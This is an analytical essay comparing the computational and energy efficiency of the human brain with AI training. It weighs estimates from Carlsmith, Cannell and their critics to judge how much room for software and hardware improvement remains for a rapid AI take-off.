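Forethought's gap of five orders of magnitude between AI training and a human lifetime's learning depends on a model that did not exist when the paper came out. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for any training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times a human lifetime's learning. With that figure, the gap is 2.7 orders, and if everything else is unchanged, the room for software improvement shrinks from 12 orders to 9.7. At the usual estimate of a threefold improvement each year, the difference equals almost five years of algorithmic progress.

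OpenAI has since released a model named GPT-6, which probably used much less than 10²⁹ FLOP. Nvidia's chief executive said it was trained on more than 100,000 chips. If 100,000 Blackwell chips ran at their full 8-bit rating for 100 days, they would perform 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than a twentieth of Forethought's figure. The 100 days is a guess, and chips run well below their rating in real programs.

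The relevant gap is between the compute a person uses to learn and the compute needed to train an AI that is as capable as a person. That gap would be 2.7 orders of magnitude if a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were that capable, and 5 orders if AI needed 10²⁹ FLOP to reach that level. Models in 2026 exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others, so it is unclear which figure is closer. Using the largest current training run as the yardstick seems wrong, because the gap would then grow each time a company bought more chips, even if its software had not changed.

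This choice affects forecasts of how fast AI could progress. Davidson and Houlden think that ten years of AI progress could fit into one year only if the ceiling were more than ten orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated laboratory. Room for improvement of 12 orders of magnitude meets that condition, while 9.7 narrowly misses it. Researchers would also have used up some of the room available today by the time such a laboratory existed.

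### Whether evolution counts as training

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out the very long evolutionary search that produced the newborn's brain. Including that search could easily erase the brain's advantage. A single chain of ancestors, one alive at a time over the last five million years, would have used about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each had a brain worth 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and somewhat less allowing for their smaller brains. That total roughly equals or exceeds Forethought's figure for GPT-6, without counting anyone else alive at the time or any earlier animal.

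But very little of what those ancestors learned reached the next generation through their genes. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while storing one byte per synapse would take at least 100,000 gigabytes. So genes can't have passed on the settings of individual synapses, the way a company can pass on a trained model. They could pass on a general plan of the brain, a set of drives and a good way of learning.

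AI researchers also have to find the equivalents of those things, and the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run also excludes the experiments they use to do it. One estimate put experiments at 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At that share, including them raises the AI side about tenfold. A fair comparison counts the search on both sides or on neither. Leaving it out is reasonable when the question is how efficient learning can be once someone has the method. If the question is how hard the method is to find, the brain's only evidence is evolution's long search. That evidence is discouraging, though engineers can search far more cleverly than mutation and selection do.

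### What the uncertainty in FLOP changes

Carlsmith calls his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and says the science is far from settled. Researchers can record from only a limited number of neurons at once, and they don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for. More data may not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything, and failed to recover a meaningful account of how it processed information. Experts' estimates therefore depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Some start with a simple model and add complexity only when the evidence requires it, while others start with all the brain's biology and leave details out only when the evidence shows they can.

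This uncertainty affects energy per operation and learning in opposite directions. The table compares the brain with a Rubin data centre in 16-bit arithmetic and with a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Brain's FLOP per second | Brain's lead in energy per operation | Brain's lead in operations to learn | Lead in energy to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.3× | 50,000× | 16,000× |
| 10¹⁵ | 31× | 500× | 16,000× |
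| 10¹⁷ | 3,100× | 5× | 16,000× |
| 10¹⁸ | 31,000× | 0.5× | 16,000× |

The last column stays the same because it does not depend on FLOP. A brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. The training run would use about 87 million kilowatt-hours at the data centre's rated efficiency, and more in practice. This is good evidence that the training run takes far more energy to learn than a brain does, but not of where the difference comes from.

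Whether the room for improvement is in software or hardware matters for the feedback argument. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ FLOP per second, chips already use less energy per operation than the brain, and nearly all the room is in software, which AI could improve without new hardware. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, AI training already uses only five times as many operations as human learning. The room is then mostly in hardware, where improvements have to wait for chips to be designed and manufactured, and conventional chips have perhaps a 200-fold gain left. The popular figure of 10¹⁸ would mean that AI training already uses fewer operations than human learning.

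*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* gives a range of estimates for the brain's computation that goes up to 10²⁸ operations a second. If the top estimate is right, the brain is not evidence that digital computers have room to improve. A digital computer running at that speed would need at least 29 megawatts, even if each operation erased only one bit at the Landauer limit. The brain would still show that intelligence is possible on 20 watts, but only in something that doesn't compute the way chips do.

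### One person against a whole library

Comparing a training run with one lifetime also assumes that they produce similar results. A person learns one or two languages well, one profession, and how to get around in the world. A leading language model learns dozens of languages, most programming languages, and at least the textbook knowledge of law, medicine and physics. If its knowledge equaled that of 500 specialists who had each studied for 30 years, their learning would have taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, as much as the training run, and the brain would have no advantage in the number of operations needed.

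The figure of 500 is made up and is probably too high. Specialists share most of what they learned as children, so adding up their whole lives counts that learning 500 times. Much of a model's knowledge is also shallower than an expert's, and models have trouble with things that most experienced workers do, such as judging whether a new research idea is any good. But comparing the model with one person is no fairer, because a company that wanted only a single engineer's knowledge could presumably train a smaller model on less data. The brain's advantage should be measured against that smaller model.

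This objection barely weakens the evidence about data per skill. AlphaGo Zero learned only Go, so the range of skills it learned can't explain why it needed 5 million games. But it learned in three days and played better than any human, so needing a lot of data doesn't have to hold back a system that can generate its own.

### From existence to discovery

Even if all these objections fail and brain-like efficiency is possible on digital hardware, researchers would still have to find out how to achieve it, and having a working example may not help them much. Biologists have had a map of the connections between all 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

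Powerful enough hardware doesn't produce the software. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, enough for 400 brains on Carlsmith's central estimate. Carlsmith warned that year against inferring that human-level AI was close, since people might afford to run such a system long before they could afford to train it or knew how to.

The amount of room also says nothing about how hard each improvement would be. In Eth and Davidson's example of automated research on a fixed stock of chips, the first doubling of software takes a month, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If r is instead 1.2, with the same λ of 1, each takes 11 per cent less time. Assuming that r never changes, closing the gaps would take this long:

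| Gap in software | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 orders (human learning, from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | 3 years | 6 months |
| 5 orders (human learning, from 10²⁹ FLOP) | 33 years | 8 months |
| 12 orders (Forethought's limit) | 33,000 years | 9 months |

If the smaller estimate of the gap is correct, automated research might match the efficiency of human learning within a few years, even with r below 1. Forethought sees much more room for improvement beyond the brain, but that would matter only if returns to research stayed high or the supply of chips kept growing.

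## The brain as evidence that limits are near

Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on nervous systems, and every watt a brain uses has to come from food. If natural selection has already made brains about as efficient as physics allows, machines that catch up with them will have little further to go. The engineer Jacob Cannell made a detailed case for this view in 2022. It has four steps:

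1. A computer that stores bits reliably and sends them along wires needs far more energy than the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit must dissipate.
2. Evolution has brought the brain to within about a factor of ten of this higher, practical minimum.
3. Chips as efficient as the brain will therefore have used up most of the gain available to chips.
4. Better hardware can then add little to a rapid take-off, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks.

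Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the forecast in the last step. Cannell rejects that forecast but doesn't expect progress to stall. In the discussion of *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, Cannell forecasts mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" growth that reaches a singularity around 2048.

### Seventy million erasures per signal

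At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Cannell estimates that about 10¹⁴ signals cross synapses each second, so the brain has enough energy for 70 million erasures per signal. If each signal were equivalent to one erasure, the brain would be using 70 million times the minimum energy.

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Yudkowsky points out that neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again, and concludes that engineers could in principle build a mind that computes far more efficiently than a brain.

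In reply, Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, which gives each signal about 10⁻¹³ joules. A machine a million times more efficient would have to do the same job with about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or roughly one electronvolt (eV). By Cannell's reckoning, that is barely enough for a conventional computer to handle a single bit reliably, and a synapse does much more. It stores the strength of a connection, multiplies the incoming signal by that strength, and adjusts it as the brain learns.

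The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much computation a signal represents, which can't be determined from the Landauer limit. Professor Kaplan, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy consulted, says that using the limit to cap the brain's computation is like using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. The cap is valid but far too high to be a useful estimate.

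### Cannell's estimates for wires and synapses

Cannell starts with the energy a reliable bit needs. At the Landauer limit, about 0.02 eV at room temperature, a bit is little more reliable than a coin toss. The error rate is about 2 per cent at 0.1 eV and about 1 in 10¹⁷ at 1 eV, so a dependable digital bit takes some 50 times the Landauer energy.

He then models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Passing a bit from one tile to the next takes the energy of one bit, between 0.1 eV with heavy error correction and 1 eV without it. He estimates that the brain contains a million kilometres of wiring, which carries about 10 bits a second on average. Multiplying these figures gives between 0.1 and 1 watt.

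Synapses need more energy per operation because they signal with varying numbers of ions instead of zeros and ones. If N ions carry a signal, their number varies randomly by roughly √N, so a synapse can distinguish only about √N levels. Eight-bit precision requires 256 levels, and therefore about 65,000 (256²) ions. At 0.1 eV per ion, one multiplication takes about 6,600 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Part of the brain | Work per second | Cannell's minimum power |
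|---|---|---|
| Wiring | 10 bits along a million kilometres | 0.1 to 1 watt |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications | 0.1 to 1 watt |
| Both | | 0.2 to 2 watts |

The brain uses 5 to 50 times this minimum if it runs on 10 watts, as Cannell assumes, and 10 to 100 times if it runs on 20 watts.

The energy estimate for synapses depends heavily on their assumed precision, because each extra bit quadruples the energy. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits in one region of the brain, which would need only about 1,000 ions, 64 times fewer than eight bits. He chose eight partly because artificial networks seem to need five to eight bits to learn, and he argues that the most precise synapses use most of the energy anyway. His conclusion also depends heavily on the wires, which would still need up to a watt even if synapses needed almost no energy.

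### Size and speed

A smaller brain would have shorter wires. Cannell allows about a cubic nanometre for each ion and each nanometre of wire, and concludes that the brain could be a tenth to a hundredth of its present width. He thinks heat is part of the reason the brain is not that small. A brain a tenth as wide would have a hundredth of the surface area, and with the same power and no cooling it would reach almost 1,200 kelvin.

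Blood carries heat away from real brains. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the announcement of a public contest to test these claims, argued that a smaller brain might be no hotter. If the width halves, the wires are half as long and use half the power. The surface shrinks to a quarter, so twice as much heat has to cross each square centimetre. But the heat travels only half as far, so the same temperature difference drives twice the flow. Cannell replied that he had calculated the temperature of an uncooled brain as a starting point, and he did not count this part of his argument among his core claims.

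Running faster also takes more energy. Chips run about a million times faster than neurons, but Cannell calculates that a brain-sized circuit of the most efficient kind would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster than a brain. With only 10 watts, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. He argues that the large one is better for learning, because he estimates that a lifetime's experience amounts to about 10¹⁵ bits, roughly what the brain's synapses can store.

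In 2022 he estimated that 1,000 graphics processors could hold a network the size of the brain and run 1,000 copies of it, using about a kilowatt per copy. That is similar to the 600 watts per copy for Nvidia's Rubin processors.

### How far to trust evolution

Cannell also takes the repeated appearance of similar solutions as evidence that the brain is well designed. Primates, whales and elephants separately evolved brains with around 10¹⁴ synapses. He adds in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that similar circuits evolved in distant lineages, and that AI researchers then found the same general solution, neural networks.

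Physicists have drawn different conclusions from the brain's high energy use. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy, because the brain uses so much of the body's supply. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, since biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Both may be right, because natural selection can make the best use of cells and ions and still produce a brain far from the Landauer limit. Cannell's second step, however, requires both that the brain use biological materials well and that engineers using other materials could do little better.

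### Thermodynamic limits and engineering limits

DaemonicSigil objects that Cannell treats the energy that holds a bit in place as energy the computer must lose. A 1 eV barrier makes a bit reliable, but a machine could lower the barrier, reset the bit and raise the barrier again, recovering most of the energy. Only the Landauer amount, about 0.02 eV per erased bit, has to become heat. On this reasoning, multiplying two 8-bit numbers requires at most 16 erasures, or 0.32 eV, which is about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit doesn't have to use energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

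Cannell answers that conventional chips do turn all the energy of each bit into heat, and that the 0.32 eV figure leaves out the thousands of components and connections in a real multiplier. He concedes that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. This matters for take-off because a limit on conventional machines applies only until someone builds another kind.

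DaemonicSigil then calculated the time and energy needed to reset a bit in *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit*. Cannell objected that the result was an average over many bits, while a logic circuit needs each individual bit to be right. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy was an average, and that errors were extremely rare in each operation. Cannell's better objection was that lowering a barrier changes the state of something else in the machine, which must either keep track of that change or spend the full energy to erase it. A computer that keeps track of every such change is reversible, so the low energy figure is possible in principle but requires a very different machine.

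In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes argued that chip wires lose around 500,000 times as much energy as they need to. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and the energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage.

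Byrnes thinks engineers could remove most of this loss with tiny converters that raise the voltage beside each transistor, or with switches that respond to much lower voltages. He calls a million-fold reduction "very hard but not impossible" and doesn't expect it soon. An IBM group that worked on one kind of converter seems to have given up.

Wires on real chips lose about as much energy as Cannell's tile model predicts, which he took as support for the model. Byrnes considers the match a coincidence, because a standard formula gives a similar figure from the voltage that chips happen to use. Another participant in the contest described a commercial coaxial cable that would break Cannell's limit. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view but became "much more skeptical" and now thinks the tile model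 "seems likely invalid". He judged the entries as a layman, so his verdict is weaker evidence than the physics arguments in them.

The tile model therefore fails as a law of physics, but conventional chips may still be fairly near their limit. Ho and colleagues based their finding of 200-fold room for improvement on the electrical properties of real wires, not on the tile model. Their estimate assumes the present kind of transistors and wires, an assumption Byrnes hopes to escape.

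### Reversible computing

Ordinary logic destroys information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, there is no way to tell whether the inputs were 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A reversible computer keeps enough information to recover the inputs. Intermediate results would soon fill its memory, but it can copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear them.

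*Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces this line of research to Charles Bennett's work in 1973. Later papers examined the trade-off between the time and memory that reversible programs need. For instance, running a calculation forwards and then backwards roughly doubles the number of steps.

The hardware is a bigger problem. Cannell expects reversible circuits to be slower, larger and more vulnerable to noise, and he says their designers have not worked out how to keep all the parts synchronized. He describes the field as little more than one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy in 2020 that statistical physicists paid little attention to the field because they considered it a non-starter.

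This neglect is weak evidence about what automated researchers could achieve. Experts may see no way forward, or the few people working on these approaches may simply be unable to do much while the rest of the industry improves ordinary chips. If AI supplied far more research effort, someone could try the neglected approaches properly. But a company would first have to learn to manufacture the new circuits, which would take too long to help with a take-off lasting days or weeks.

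### What electricity costs beside a salary

Many of Cannell's critics think the physics matters less than the price of electricity. A device that draws 20 watts uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $17.50 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose that a human AI researcher costs $200,000 a year. A machine that did the same work could waste a lot of energy and still be cheaper to power:

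| Power compared with a brain | Electricity per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same (20 watts) | 175 kWh | $17.50 |
| 100 times | 17,500 kWh | $1,750 |
| 1,000 times | 175,000 kWh | $17,500 |
| 10,000 times | 1.75 million kWh | $175,000 |

The machine would also work day and night. According to a comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, electricity for a server that uses 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost well below the local minimum wage, and the world would run out of AI chips long before it ran out of electricity for them.

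An H100 chip cost about ten times as much as five years of its electricity. At that ratio, the 1,000-fold machine would cost about $190,000 a year for chips and electricity, so a company would gain little by replacing a researcher with it unless it worked faster or better. The 100-fold machine would cost about $19,000 a year, far less than a researcher.

Cannell largely agrees, with two exceptions. Efficiency matters more for robots because they have to carry their power supply, and total power limits how many machines can run at once. By his figures, the world's entire power production of under 5 terawatts could support only 250 million machines that each use 20 kilowatts.

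The world's AI chips needed about 10 gigawatts in January 2026. That would power half a million automated researchers at 20 kilowatts each, 10 million at one kilowatt, or 500 million at the brain's 20 watts. Even half a million would be a large workforce, so poor energy efficiency would not prevent the first automated researchers from being useful. It would matter later, when adding more of them required new power plants.

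Power consumption is also a poor guide to ability. Another participant in the contest noted that Albert Einstein did not use twice as much power as an average person, so the difference in ability must have come from something like software. Cannell's claim that the brain is efficient does not cover the methods people learn, such as ways of reasoning or of discovering new theories. He also accepts that brains are very inefficient at some tasks that evolution never selected for, such as multiplying large numbers.

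### Limits on larger and faster brains

Biology supplies further evidence that brains have little room to improve. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes how neurons usually become larger and lie further apart as brains grow, so signals take longer to travel between them. Thicker axons (the fibres that carry signals) are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40 per cent. Wiring also takes up a greater share of a larger brain, leaving less space for the cells that do the computing.

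Primates partly avoid this problem because most of their neurons stay small. A human brain fits 86 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with the same number would weigh 45 kilograms.

Shrinking the axons would save space, but noise prevents it. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny gates that thermal vibration can open by accident. A thick axon has enough channels for their errors to cancel out. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that an axon becomes too noisy to work at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send over a hundred.

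One objection in the contest was that Cannell has to show that the brain's constraints also apply to machines. Some clearly do, in a weaker form. Chips spend much of their energy moving data, just as communication uses four-fifths of the energy in the human cortex. But signals in a machine travel much faster. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres. At half the speed of light, a signal could cross a data centre a kilometre wide in about seven microseconds, though network equipment would add some delay. A machine can therefore be far larger than a brain before distance slows it down as much.

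Noise affects both transistors and ion channels, and overcoming it takes either more energy or more parts. But engineers can adopt a new kind of switch, while evolution has to modify existing cells. Heat limits both brains and computers, but a data centre can pump coolant through its machines and spread them over a large area.

Unlike brains, machines are not limited by food. Gorillas and chimpanzees spend up to eight hours a day finding food, and by one account human brains could grow as large as they did only because cooking made more calories available. A 20-watt energy budget shaped the brain's whole design, but a data center that draws 100 megawatts has no comparable constraint.

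Dettmers is more pessimistic about hardware than Cannell. He claims that nobody can manufacture machines as efficient as the brain, even if the brain shows that such efficiency is possible. Current manufacturing methods lend this some support. A brain grows its connections in three dimensions and stores each connection's strength at the connection itself, while factories make chips in flat layers and usually keep most of the memory apart from the processor. Cannell expects chips that combine memory and processing to reach about 10 watts per mind eventually. If Dettmers is right, chips will stop improving before they match the brain's efficiency.

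A commenter suggested growing brain tissue in vats, which would avoid the manufacturing problem. Cannell replied that the tissue would take too long to train. It would presumably learn at the speed of living neurons, so each generation might need years or decades, far too long for a fast feedback loop.

### Two claims about two kinds of efficiency

The brain can support both sides of the debate. The case for large gains is strongest for learning, while the case for nearby limits concerns the energy each operation takes, so both can be true.

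Cannell doubts that much better algorithms exist, since evolution and AI researchers both settled on neural networks. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. Their agreement on the general approach does not rule out better versions of it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If today's methods need about 5 × 10²⁶ to reach human level, his estimate implies that better methods could do the same with between a fifth and a five-hundredth of the compute.

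The table shows how long these gains would last if algorithms kept improving threefold a year and chips 40 per cent a year. The hardware rows start from a Rubin data centre, which uses about 31 times as much energy per operation as the brain on Carlsmith's central estimate.

| What improves | Total gain | Years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, if human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP | 5× | 1.5 |
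| Learning, if human level takes 10²⁴ FLOP | 500× | 6 |
| Chips, up to the brain's efficiency | 31× | 10 |
| Chips, up to 10 times the brain's efficiency | 310× | 17 |
| Chips, up to a million times the brain's efficiency | 31 million× | 51 |

If Cannell is right about hardware, chip efficiency could keep growing exponentially until the early 2040s. If engineers could approach the Landauer limit, that growth could continue into the 2070s. The learning rows end at human efficiency, so they don't cover methods better than the brain's. Such methods might not exist, but if they do, they might extend growth by many years.

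All these durations would shrink if AI sped up the research. Tripling the pace of chip research would use up the 310-fold gain in less than six years. Factory delays would probably prevent that, but software faces no such delays. If algorithms improved nine times as fast as they do now, a 500-fold gain in learning could be used up within eight months.

The brain's efficiency does little to rule out such a burst. Cannell's argument against it depends partly on how many chips exist. He assumed that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI processors, together capable of about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the next level took ten times as much, training the next level would take all of them more than a week. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of 15 million H100s, enough to do it in under a day. No company controls them all, but the limited supply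 of chips becomes less of an obstacle every year, even if brains are as efficient as Cannell believes.
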